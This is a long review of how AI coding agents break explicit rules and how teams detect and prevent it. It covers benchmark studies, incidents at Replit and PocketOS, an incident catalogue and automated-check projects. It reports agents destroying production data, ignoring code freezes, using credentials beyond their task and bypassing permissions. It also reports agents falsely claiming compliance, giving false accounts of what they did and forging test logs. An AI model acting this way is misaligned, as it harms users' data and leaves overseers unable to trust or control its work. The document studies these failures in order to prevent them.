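Agents often fail to disclose that they broke a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* classified the final reports after 178 violations in its simulated workplaces. The agent disclosed the violation in 67 reports, falsely claimed compliance in 60, described the action without calling it a violation in 49, and omitted it in two. These cases came from tasks on which the agent broke the rule only after the researchers pressed it to finish, so the proportions may not apply to other violations. The rules were legitimate,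 such as required approvals, which makes the false reports harder to defend than an undisclosed refusal to store a password.

The agent's reasoning can be more informative than its final report. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants that had to choose environmentally certified suppliers. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. The two models most likely to break the rule without mentioning it were among the four that complied most often, so violations by a model that usually complies may still be hard to find.

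**Open objection** lets the person in charge decide knowing the agent's concern. The agent can follow the rule and explain the danger, or decline and say so. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. Claude should also be open about any part of a task it is not doing fully, which the blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers a good rule for people too.

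The same constitution explains why a developer might want either obedience or judgement. Clear rules make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate, but following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic generally favours judgement but accepts that firm rules make more sense when mistakes would be severe.

An objection must come early enough to affect the decision. Kimi-K3's advice to seek a security review came too late to protect the files, which were already public. A project can also suppress objections. Saebo and colleagues' rule about sending complete user records also banned adding privacy warnings, so an agent that sent the complete records but put a warning in the code would still have broken the rule.

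Escalation is the best option when the harm would be hard to reverse or the user has no authority to change the rule. For example, an agent could ask the company's privacy team whether the agreement permits exporting personal data before it does so. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, written for human software engineers in 1999, supports this approach. It requires engineers to report significant problems to their employer or client and to make important trade-offs clear. They may depart from professional standards only when this is "ethically or technically justified". When they detect a significant violation of the code, they should normally raise it with the people involved before going to an appropriate authority.

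An agent that escalates every doubtful instruction leaves people with most of the work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies coding agents that encounter faults in their environment, therefore counts it as an error when an agent hands over a problem it could still have solved, as well as when it keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it cannot proceed. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that an agent's freedom to override instructions should match its level of autonomy.

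An agent also needs someone to escalate to. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models could commit blackmail. Giving them a channel for raising concerns reduced harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. Blackmail is very different from breaking a questionable coding rule, but the result suggests that some agents break rules partly because they have no acceptable alternative. Saebo and colleagues did not test such a channel. They also did not score refusals, so their violation rates do not show how often an agent openly declined to follow a bad rule.

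## Production incidents in which agents broke explicit orders

The public evidence about a production incident is usually the customer's account, the supplier's reply and the explanation the agent gave when asked. These sources can often establish what the agent did, but they are much weaker evidence of why it did it. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers can record every instruction the agent receives and every command it runs.

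### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building a web front end for a database of business contacts. He used Replit, a platform that supplies a coding agent and hosts the finished app and its database. Lemkin worked without a developer and told the agent in ordinary language what to build. According to SaaStr, the work had taken more than 100 hours over nine days.

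The public accounts give this order of events:

1. In the days before the deletion, Lemkin repeatedly declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent kept changing it. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.
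2. On 17 July, Lemkin and the agent rewrote the app's main pages. The agent then deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,196 companies, while a freeze was in force.
3. On 18 July, Lemkin described the deletion in a series of posts. The agent had told him that Replit could not restore the database. He tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked.
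4. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

The agent could reach the live data because Replit gave each app a single database for both development and real customers, as the company acknowledged in a blog post carried by PulseAugur. Lemkin had assumed that there were two. With only one, any destructive command the agent ran while developing the app would destroy production data.

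Lemkin recovered the records. *Artificial intelligence*, a heise online report on the case, describes the app as a demonstration containing real data and estimates his loss at around 100 hours of work.

Replit responded by separating the two databases. It also developed a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could read the company's documentation. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

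According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. SaaStr welcomed Replit's changes but objected that they still do not enforce a code freeze.

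### What the agent wrote about itself

Much of the news coverage repeated the agent's apology, in which it wrote that it had panicked. Some of its statements can be compared with other evidence:

| The agent's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It ran commands without permission during a freeze | Masad confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin had complained of ignored freezes |
| It destroyed "months of work in seconds" | Lemkin had been building the app for nine days and recovered the data |
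| Rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database | Rollback worked |
| It panicked when its database queries returned nothing | None beyond the agent's own account |

The third statement was the most dangerous because it might have led Lemkin to give up on the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent made the error partly because it lacked access to that documentation.

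A model writes its explanation of an incident afterwards, using the conversation, which can suggest the answer. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". An agent that just agreed with the question would have produced much the same confession, whatever had caused the deletion. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

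Lack of skill cannot explain the broken freeze, since an agent obeys a freeze by doing nothing. If the agent's queries really did return nothing, it may have wrongly concluded that there was no data to lose. That would help explain why it chose a destructive command, but not why it ran any command at all during the freeze.

The agent may also have lost the order when its context was compacted during 100 hours of work. But Lemkin kept repeating the order and the agent kept breaking it, so one missing message can't explain all the breaches. The repeated breaches are better evidence of governance deficiency than the apology is, although they rest on Lemkin's account, and a session log could still reveal another cause. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion whatever the cause.

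### A deletion at PocketOS in April 2026

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental companies. Its founder described the incident in a post of 25 April 2026 (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company Railway published its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on the main facts.

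On 24 April, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found that a login credential did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

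The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars they had booked. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Both companies confirmed that Railway later recovered the data (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

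Crane and Railway disagree about the safeguards. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, and that he had created this one only to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens but concedes that its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, but Railway says it keeps separate copies offsite and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

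The risk existed before the PocketOS incident. When another customer asked about a volume lost on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that API deletions were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the web dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended that period to API deletions.

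### Which order did the PocketOS agent break?

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken. One banned destructive or irreversible git commands that the user had not requested. The agent argued that deleting a volume was far worse than anything this rule mentioned. A careful engineer would agree, but the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, which was a request to a hosting company and not a git command. The agent also quoted an emphatic instruction never to guess, which did apply.

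Crane presents the confession as proof that the agent knowingly ignored its rules. The agent could quote the rules, and Crane recognised the wording, which is good evidence that they were in context when it wrote the reply. But the confession does not show that the agent considered them before sending the request. In the same reply, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it misunderstood the system and failed to check, rather than knowingly destroying a customer's data.

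The agent was skilled enough to find a token and write a valid request. It apparently did not know how Railway's volumes relate to its environments, but it could have read the documentation or asked Crane. Because it had been ordered not to guess, this was partly a governance failure. The case for deliberate disobedience is weaker than in the Replit incident, where the user had told the agent to change nothing.

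Better permissions would have prevented the deletion whichever explanation is right. A token for managing domains should not be able to delete a database. Crane concludes that written rules cannot be the only protection, and that the systems an agent calls must enforce limits themselves.

More capable models still make this sort of mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it in July 2026. The backups saved only part of the data.

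### A catalogue of 547 incidents

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), Al Hasan and Biswas looked for patterns across incidents, starting with 16,586 issues, or public problem reports, from the GitHub repositories of 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people then reviewed these and confirmed 547. The researchers excluded attacks, set-up errors and bugs that caused no wider damage because they wanted to study harm that arose during ordinary work.

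The first author drafted the categories from earlier research and a sample of 118 issues. Two more annotators trained on 100 issues and then coded two test sets separately. Their agreement with the first author was almost perfect (0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). An incident could belong to several categories, so the percentages below add up to more than 100%.

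| Category | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed an access control or permission | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the project's state or earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
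| Presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Leaked passwords or other secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

The researchers rated 326 incidents (59.6%) as high or critical severity, but not all of these involved a broken order. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. The researchers attribute this to a lack of cost awareness, which is closer to poor judgement than to disobedience.

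### "Do NOT modify any existing code"

One issue from September 2025 describes two failures with different causes. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live application on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code on Cloudflare's servers, and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code."

The agent changed `wrangler.toml`, the application's configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there.

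Separately, the agent added a library for Amazon's storage service without checking that it would run on Cloudflare. The application crashed, and the developer had to urgently restore an earlier version.

Adding the library did not break the order, because it was new code. The agent either did not know the library was incompatible or failed to test it, so this was a failure to produce working software. A more capable model would be less likely to make that mistake.

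Changing the configuration broke the order, at least as the developer meant it. The agent may have read "code" as excluding configuration files, or the new feature may have required a configuration change, in which case the agent could have stopped and asked. The developer's complaint doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the order was still in the agent's context. The false report is harder to excuse, since the agent could have checked whether the file had changed with one command. Write protection on `wrangler.toml` would have blocked the edit, and the developer could have lifted it if the feature needed the change.

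Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned causes to the incidents. The most common, in 244 cases (44.6%), was failing to put the user's constraints before the task. The cause labels are less reliable than the categories because public issues rarely include a full record of the session. Some of the study's evidence comes from agents' own admissions, such as one that it had been "taking shortcuts", and these have the same weakness as the confessions at Replit and PocketOS. In a sample of 15 cases, the researchers traced nine failures to the model and six to the harness.

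### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times an agent could have failed, but people don't file issues when an agent respects a code freeze. If the 547 incidents came from a million sessions, the rate would be about one in 1,800, and if they came from 100 million, about one in 183,000. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because many developers never report a failure, companies often handle theirs privately, and dramatic losses attract more reports than small breaches.

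The 40.4% figure is the share of collected incidents that involved a broken instruction, not the chance that an agent will break one. It also doesn't show that agents break rules more often than they fail for lack of skill, because the researchers removed bugs with no wider impact. Those would have included most cases of an agent writing code that didn't work.

The data also cannot be used to estimate the risk of each task, as the researchers caution. Bug fixing and configuration account for more than 65% of the incidents. This may be because the risk rises with an agent's power to change things, as they conclude, or simply because developers give agents more of this work.

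Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Category labels assigned to each month's incidents rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, but this may reflect only a growing number of users. Labels for lost context fell from 22 in September to 5 the following January. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with larger context windows may be responsible, but many of the issues do not record which model was used.

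## A twelve-week project governed by automated checks

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) follows one project for twelve weeks, from first experiment to deployed product, whereas incident reports describe a project only at the moment something went wrong. One engineer directed Claude agents that wrote the code, and he read almost none of it. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he changed the project so that software would catch or prevent it.

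### The project and its scale

The engineer is a software engineering professor at a US university and one of the paper's authors. In 2024 the US Department of Justice updated its digital accessibility guidance, giving large public bodies until April 2026 to make their electronic documents usable by people with disabilities. His university had no licence for a commercial service, so instructors were correcting slides and readings by hand.

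The system he built corrects accessibility problems in PowerPoint, Word, Excel and PDF files. Some corrections are mechanical, such as increasing the contrast between text and background. Others need a model's judgement, such as describing a picture for blind readers or deciding the reading order of the parts of a slide. The system also has to record which accessibility requirement led to each change.

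Work began in March 2026. The engineer was responsible for the goals, acceptance criteria, architectural direction, validation and deployment decisions. Claude wrote the code, and the engineer directed it entirely through the chat window of Anthropic's plug-in for Visual Studio Code. He avoided reading the code to test whether its quality would hold up without constant human inspection. By the end, the repository had 18,662 commits, an average of 222 a day.

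| Part of the repository | Lines |
|---|---|
| Production code | 420,000 |
| Tests and other checks that run the code | 405,000 |
| Documentation for agents | 247,000 |
| Static checks | 238,000 |
| Tooling | 162,000 |
| Infrastructure for running agents | 110,000 |

The last five rows total 1.16 million lines, or about 2.75 lines of support for every line of the product. They include 577 static checks specific to the project and more than 13,000 test methods in C# alone. The project cost about $60,000, including $50,000 for the engineer's salary and $2,000 for Claude subscriptions.

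### Agents that audited other agents

The project had architectural rules about which components could use which others. At first, the engineer wrote these rules into instructions for a group of agents that read the repository and looked for violations. When the repository outgrew one agent's context window, he divided it into zones and had agents audit one zone at a time. The audits were expensive and could give different answers about the same code. Meanwhile, the code drifted further from the intended architecture.

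The engineer concluded that the architecture had no lasting form that a program could use. He therefore created a typed component catalogue, in which each zone became an object in code with fixed fields for the folders it covers, its kind of boundary and the checks that apply to it. At first, the auditing agents used the catalogue to decide what to inspect. The engineer then replaced them, zone by zone, with static checks and tests that used the same catalogue.

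For the company with the invoice button, the user interface entry in such a catalogue might cover the folder `ui/` and allow imports only from the business logic. A static check would read the import statements in every file in that folder and reject any change that imported the database layer. It would give the same answer every time, and the amount of code it could cover would not be limited by a context window. It could still miss a workaround, just as the import check in Canedo's experiment missed one when programs passed one service to another at start-up.

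### Giving agents the relevant rules before they edit

The agents that wrote the code often lacked information about which checks, conventions and component boundaries applied to a change. They made plausible edits that broke a rule, and one of the project's checks rejected the work. Light checks ran at each commit, stricter ones before a merge and the strictest before deployment. By the time a later check failed, the agent making the repair might no longer have the context in which the code was written. Agents eventually fixed these errors, but wasted time and tokens on them.

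The repository already contained the missing information, scattered among the catalogue, the checks, the repair guides and the written conventions. The engineer built a mechanism to select the relevant parts:

1. Before an agent starts work, the mechanism receives a list of the files that the change is likely to touch.
2. It looks up the rules that govern those files.
3. It adds those rules, and no others, to the agent's task description.
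4. The agent edits the code, and the usual checks still run afterwards.

This change addresses discovery failure. The agents fixed the violations once a check reported them, so inability probably did not cause them. Davis and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred before and after the change, so its effect is unknown.

In one incident, the engineer chose to "assume that you are the problem". Davis and colleagues recommend that engineers in general do the same when an agent fails a task, and look for a better way to frame, divide or constrain the work before deciding that the model is incapable. This habit is useful for getting work done, but it has a weakness as a way to diagnose failures, because an engineer who always blames the framing of the task will never identify a real limit on task capability.

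### Catching a failure or making it impossible

Davis and colleagues divide the engineer's responses to agent failures into two groups. Controls, such as tests and static checks, detect a failure after it happens, while architectural changes remove the agent's means of causing it. In one architectural change, the project defined a closed list of the repairs that code may apply to a document. The type system accepts only those repairs, so an agent can't invent a new kind in passing.

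In the invoice example, a check that rejects database imports is a control. If the company instead ran the website's interface as a separate program without the database password, the interface code could not query the invoice table, whatever it imported. That protection is stronger, but many rules can't be enforced by making violations impossible. For example, no type system can guarantee that an agent will write a useful test for each bug it fixes.

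The engineer kept notes on 88 incidents he considered important. Of these, 35 mainly concerned controls, 20 concerned architecture and only 2 concerned what the AI could do. The labels describe the lesson he drew from each incident rather than the cause of a failure, so these counts don't show that inability was rare.

When a failure recurred despite one mechanism, as often happened, the engineer added another. The largest group of overlapping mechanisms, 14 in all, dealt with frequent failures in the exchanges between the agent that assigned work and the agents that carried it out.

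Davis and colleagues call the whole process governance conversion, using "governance" for the controls around agents. Because agents work quickly, they expose weaknesses quickly. The engineer decides whether each failure is a one-off or a sign of a missing rule or structure. If something is missing, he builds it into the project, and later agents work within narrower limits. The controls he had set up in advance, such as checks based on the accessibility standard, were necessary, but he discovered the need for many others only after agents had made plausible changes that turned out to be wrong.

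The process depends on someone with the authority to change the project. This engineer could add a check whenever he wanted, but in a large company, the person who keeps seeing a failure may not control the build system and may have to fix each instance separately.

### Why written conventions stop being enough

According to Davis and colleagues, written conventions and human review are no longer enough as agents work faster. The project used what they call soft controls, such as templates for describing a task to an agent. But the engineer found that he had to combine these with controls that give a definite result, such as compiler-enforced types and checks that block a commit.

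A developer who makes five commits a day and follows a written rule in 99.9% of them would break it about once in 200 working days, and a colleague might well notice. At the same compliance rate, agents making this project's 222 commits a day would break the rule every four or five days, or about 19 times over the twelve weeks, and later agents may copy each violation before anyone sees it.

Davis and colleagues add that strict checks can make agents faster, because agents spend less time repairing earlier mistakes. The failure of the auditing agents supports the view that written rules were no longer enough as the project grew. But the paper has no compliance rates at different speeds, so it cannot show when soft controls stop working, or whether speed was the cause. The codebase was also growing, and a slower team with an equally large one might have had the same trouble.

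### Limits of the case

One expert produced and deployed a large system while reading very little of its code. It is unclear whether the checks made this possible, because there was no comparison project with fewer checks or with ordinary code review. The engineer later applied the same lessons to two smaller projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines, and made faster initial progress, though by then he also had more practice. New kinds of failure still appeared in these projects.

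He was also an atypical user, with sixteen years of experience in software engineering and research, and he worked on the project full-time. He reports physical strain and neglected relationships from what he describes as obsessive use of the tools, so the pace may be hard to repeat.

The engineer also wrote the notes and led their analysis, so he may have selectively remembered or recorded incidents that fitted his interpretation. Another author independently labelled ten incidents, and the two agreed on the broad class of all ten and on the narrower category of six out of seven. This suggests the categories are usable, but it doesn't test whether the mechanisms worked.

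There is little independent evidence of the product's quality. Davis and colleagues report that processed documents pass accessibility checks or do substantially better on them. One outside user corrected his course's slides and had few concerns. Others found that some documents passed the checkers but no longer had the same meaning. In response, the engineer wrote his own checks, based more closely on the accessibility standard.

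Those complaints show that a system can pass every check and still fail its users. In one case, the engineer converted about 100,000 lines of the website's code to TypeScript in two days, and the project's checks found no defects. Without an outside review or a count of defects found in use, a reader can't tell how many the checks missed. The agents also helped write the checks, and a faulty check can let defects through.

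*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) also uses the idea of governance conversion, but it describes the twelve-week case as part of "the same research line", so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Turning an instruction file into checks

Most teams don't have an expert who can write hundreds of checks. Sharma's ContextCov generates checks from rules already written in the instruction file, whereas governance conversion starts with failures.

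ContextCov first preserves the scope of each rule. If "Use pytest" appears under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a complete instruction to use the pytest tool for backend tests. Otherwise, the resulting check might wrongly apply to the whole project. ContextCov then chooses a form of enforcement to suit the rule:

| Type of rule | How ContextCov enforces it |
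|---|---|
| Commands, such as a ban on `npm run compile` | A small program runs in place of the real command, and blocks it if it breaks a rule |
| Coding standards | A static check examines the structure of the code and reports the line at fault |
| Architecture that shows in imports or file locations | A static check builds a map of the dependencies and looks for forbidden ones |
| Architecture that requires judgement | A language model reviews the change and can issue only a warning |

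A developer can read and edit the generated checks before using them. The command filter guards against mistakes but is not a security barrier, because an agent could bypass it, for instance by calling a program by its full file path.

Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from 12 Python projects. Because most of the issues predate instruction files, a model wrote an AGENTS.md file for each project from its existing documentation and settings. An agent running GPT-5.2 then attempted every task three ways: with only the instruction file, with a critic model that checked the agent's work against the file, and with ContextCov. The critic and ContextCov could each return work to the agent up to five times.

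Sharma reports both whether the software worked and whether it broke a rule, so the results fit the same categories as the invented hundred tasks:

| Method | Working, no violation | Working, with a violation | Not working, no violation | Not working, with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 110 | 49 | 91 | 50 |
| Critic model | 85 | 72 | 66 | 77 |
| ContextCov | 156 | 16 | 109 | 19 |

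ContextCov raised the number of changes that worked and broke no rule from 110 to 156. The number of working changes rose only from 159 to 172, so most of the gain came from better compliance. The agent solved 22 tasks with ContextCov that it had not solved with the instruction file alone, and failed 9 that it had solved. That difference is statistically significant, though Sharma did not correct for three comparisons. Enforcing the rules at least did not appear to make the agent worse at the tasks.

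With feedback from the critic model, the share of changes without a violation fell to 50.3%, from 67.0% with no feedback, even though the agent had extra chances to correct its work. Like the auditing agents in the twelve-week project, the critic was a language model enforcing written rules, and neither was an adequate substitute for a program that checks them.

The 88.3% compliance rate with ContextCov probably overstates the benefit, because Sharma used the same checks to give the agent feedback and to measure its compliance. An agent that satisfied a check would count as compliant even if the check misinterpreted the rule. The critic model found no fault with 30.1% of the final changes made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the instruction file alone. Sharma suggests that the critic's objections concerned matters the checks don't cover.

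The checks also raise false alarms. When Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code, they reported 5,435 violations. People reviewed a random sample of 384 and judged 82.8% to be real, so about one alarm in six was false. Some false alarms result from a design choice to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. For example, an instruction to use the package manager pnpm blocks three alternatives everywhere in the project, even if the person who wrote it meant it for a single folder. Sharma did not measure how many violations the checks miss.

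ContextCov eliminated every violation of the command and architecture rules that its checks could detect, and the violations that remained all concerned coding standards. The median task took 240 seconds with ContextCov, compared with 185 seconds with the instruction file alone.

### The case for more enforcement as models improve

GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and a stronger one might need fewer corrections. Gholinejad argues the opposite, that controls have to grow with capability. The argument concerns changes that rely on outdated knowledge, such as a decision that the team has since reversed. Gholinejad estimates how many of these get past human reviewers:

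escaped changes = r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρd)

Here r is the number of changes the agents make, k is the number of recorded facts each change relies on, and s is the chance that any one fact is out of date. The expression in square brackets is the share of changes that rely on at least one outdated fact. Reviewers read a share ρ of the changes, and d is the probability that they catch a problem in a change they read.

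Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week. With Gholinejad's illustrative values (k = 5, s = 5%, d = 80%), about 23% of changes rely on an outdated fact. If the agents make 100 changes a week, about 5 of these faulty changes go undetected. If they make 1,000, the reviewers can read only a tenth of them, and about 208 faulty changes go undetected. Automatic checks that examined every change and caught 90% of the problems would reduce that to about 23.

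In this model, a more capable agent makes matters worse because it produces more changes and each one relies on more facts. It can't reduce s, which is a property of the project's records. The model's conclusions come from assumptions rather than measurements, and those assumptions are open to question. A change that relies on an outdated fact may still be correct. A better agent might also notice that a record conflicts with the running system, or ask someone. An automatic check that enforces an outdated decision will block good work.

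Gholinejad's data give the argument mixed support. In a sample of 452 popular repositories, 220 had an instruction file. In a typical file that named paths in the repository, between 9.5% and 22% of those paths did not exist, depending on what counts as a path. If records steadily go out of date, the files left unchanged through the most commits should have had the most broken paths, but they did not. Gholinejad also offers a system of controls called OSTEON but reports no measured effect of using it.

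*Architectural Guardrails for AI-Generated Code* (Valmis, 2026) makes a simpler argument with a composite example. An agent writes customer records directly to the database, and the tests pass. The team had banned direct writes two years earlier because only its customer service interface writes the audit log. The ban was in a document that neither the agent nor the reviewer had read. A stronger model given the same prompt would not have known about the ban either. This is a good reason to give agents the relevant decisions, but it doesn't show that an agent told about the ban would still need a check to enforce it.

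Davis and colleagues expect better agents to increase the need for controls, because people will use them for more ambitious work and run more of them at once. They concede that their theory may not hold if agents become much more capable. Their own project gives some support to that doubt, because Claude did not propose new controls at first but began to suggest plausible ones as the repository accumulated examples.

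### The case that better models need less

Some people who build agents support the opposing view. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. Some of the old rules were wrong for certain projects, and others contradicted users' requests.

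In an earlier account of its work on long-running agents, Anthropic says that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that a new model may make that assumption false. One harness used a separate agent to test each stage of the work. This agent caught significant problems throughout when the harness ran Claude Opus 4.5. After the switch to Claude Opus 4.6, it was unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably but still helped on harder ones.

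These results concern written guidance and help with difficult tasks. A steady score on a coding evaluation does not prove compliance was unaffected. Anthropic still advises projects to state facts that an agent could not easily work out, such as a rule that all type definitions belong in one file. According to a transcript published by the blogger Willison, people at Anthropic still review critical changes to Claude Code by hand.

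Gillen's *From prompt rules to failing tests* tested written rules more directly. Gillen had expected to show that agents forget them, but found that current models followed explicit rules very well, while a previous-generation model given the same instruction file failed almost every time. This difference is the clearest support for the idea that better models need less enforcement. However, Claude Opus 5 omitted a required comment in more than a fifth of Tsuchida and colleagues' sessions, and Claude Fable 5.1 on its own repaired no more of Wynter's planted defects than a smaller model did.

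Gillen still recommends checks. Sessions that broke a rule passed all the functional tests and ended with a summary that reported no problems, so only a check revealed the violation. A check also works the same way when a team changes models or a person writes the code.

### What each side predicts

Gholinejad predicts that once agents produce more than people can review, a growing share of accepted changes will contradict the project's recorded decisions unless automatic checks stop them. This prediction would be wrong if greater capability alone brought that share close to zero. Davis and colleagues predict that as agents speed up, more defects will escape in teams that rely on review, but not in teams that rely on checks. They also expect teams that turn repeated failures into checks to maintain their speed, while other teams keep repairing the same faults.

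If better models need less enforcement, a check that often rejected an older model's work should rarely reject a newer model's work on the same tasks. Teams should also be able to remove written rules, and eventually some checks, without violations increasing.

Both sides could be right if one is describing the rate of violations and the other the total number. A new model that breaks a rule a tenth as often but makes ten times as many changes has a better compliance rate but commits the same number of violations. The answer may also depend on whether the agent was given the rule. Gillen's results suggest that models are getting better at following rules they have been given, while Valmis's example concerns a rule the agent never received.

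Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* proposes a compromise in which developers add a constraint only after a real failure and remove it only when a capable model has made it redundant. The case for removal is stronger for written rules than for static checks. Every line in an instruction file takes up space in the context window on every request and may conflict with another line. A static check, such as the file-length limit that Pike's *Guidelines and Guardrails Belong in Git* (2026) gives as an example, adds almost no overhead when the code complies.

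A check that never rejects anything may be redundant, or it may have stopped working. Gholinejad warns that an outdated check is worse than none, because people trust code that passes it. A team can find out which by deliberately breaking the rule and seeing whether the check rejects the change.

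## How to measure the two kinds of failure separately

A team deciding whether to pay for a better model or write more checks needs to know which of its agent's failures each would fix. It can find out by running the same tasks under five conditions and comparing the results.

### Five versions of one task

One example is the invoice button, with the rule that user-interface code must not import the database layer. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the repository, with the same model, harness and time limit.

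| Condition | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Task alone | The request for the button, without the rule in any file |
| Rule alone | The rule and a trivial task it applies to, such as displaying the customer's name with an existing business-logic function |
| Both | The request for the button, with the rule in the instruction file |
| Both, with a reminder | The same, plus the text of the rule at the end of the request |
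| Both, after feedback | A message naming the breach, sent in the same session to each agent that broke the rule in the third condition |

For every run, the team records separately whether the software works and whether the code follows the rule.

The difference in working software between the first and third conditions measures the rule's effect on the agent's ability to complete the task. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison with about eight constraints per task. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, adding the constraints raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with individual changes ranging from −4.1 to +4.5. The rules in *Constraint Decay* had a much larger effect, a drop of about 30 points. A small drop doesn't prove that a rule is easy to follow, because an agent can complete the task while ignoring the rule.

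The team should also check the code from the first condition against the rule, even though the agent never saw it. If 70% of those runs avoid database imports anyway, a compliance rate of 75% in the third condition is only weak evidence that the rule influenced the agent. *Harness-IF* used runs without the rule, along with some earlier labels, to identify rules that go against agents' habits. All 12 models it tested scored lower on those rules than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 points.

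The second condition makes the task easy, so an agent that imports the database layer just to display a name has misunderstood or disregarded the rule, whatever its skill with PDFs. If it follows the rule there but breaks it when building the button, it may be unable to design a compliant button, or it may have neglected the rule while handling the larger job.

Reminding the agent of a rule helps to separate failure to follow the rule from inability to do the task, because a reminder adds no programming skill. If compliance rises, the agent was able to follow the rule in the additional compliant runs, but without the reminder it had missed the rule, lost it or given it too little weight. The session log can show whether the instruction file was in the context window.

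Small differences between conditions may be due to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run success rates on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason et al. that detecting a 2-point improvement on that benchmark takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. A team with 20 tasks can detect only large effects.

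### Recovery after feedback

Suppose the button works in all 100 runs of the third condition, but the code follows the rule in only 40. The team tells the other 60 agents which import broke the rule, and 35 of them produce a version that works and complies, bringing the total that do both to 75.

In 35 of the 60 runs that needed help (58%), the agent recovered after someone pointed out the breach, so those tasks were within its ability, at least with that prompt. The team should report this recovery rate separately from the 75% total, which includes the 40 runs that needed no help. The message to the agent should name the breach but not supply the corrected code, because otherwise a recovery would show only that the agent can copy.

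Some of the 35 might have recovered with any second attempt. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of feedback to web-development agents, compared two sets of first attempts made under identical conditions, before any feedback. The pass-or-fail result differed between the sets for 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

To allow for this, the team can copy each of the 60 sessions and send the copy a neutral message, such as "Check your work and resubmit." If 12 of the copies recover, telling the agent which rule it broke accounts for about 23 of the 35 recoveries. All 35 are still evidence of ability, but about 12 of them are better evidence of the agent's inconsistency than of the value of feedback.

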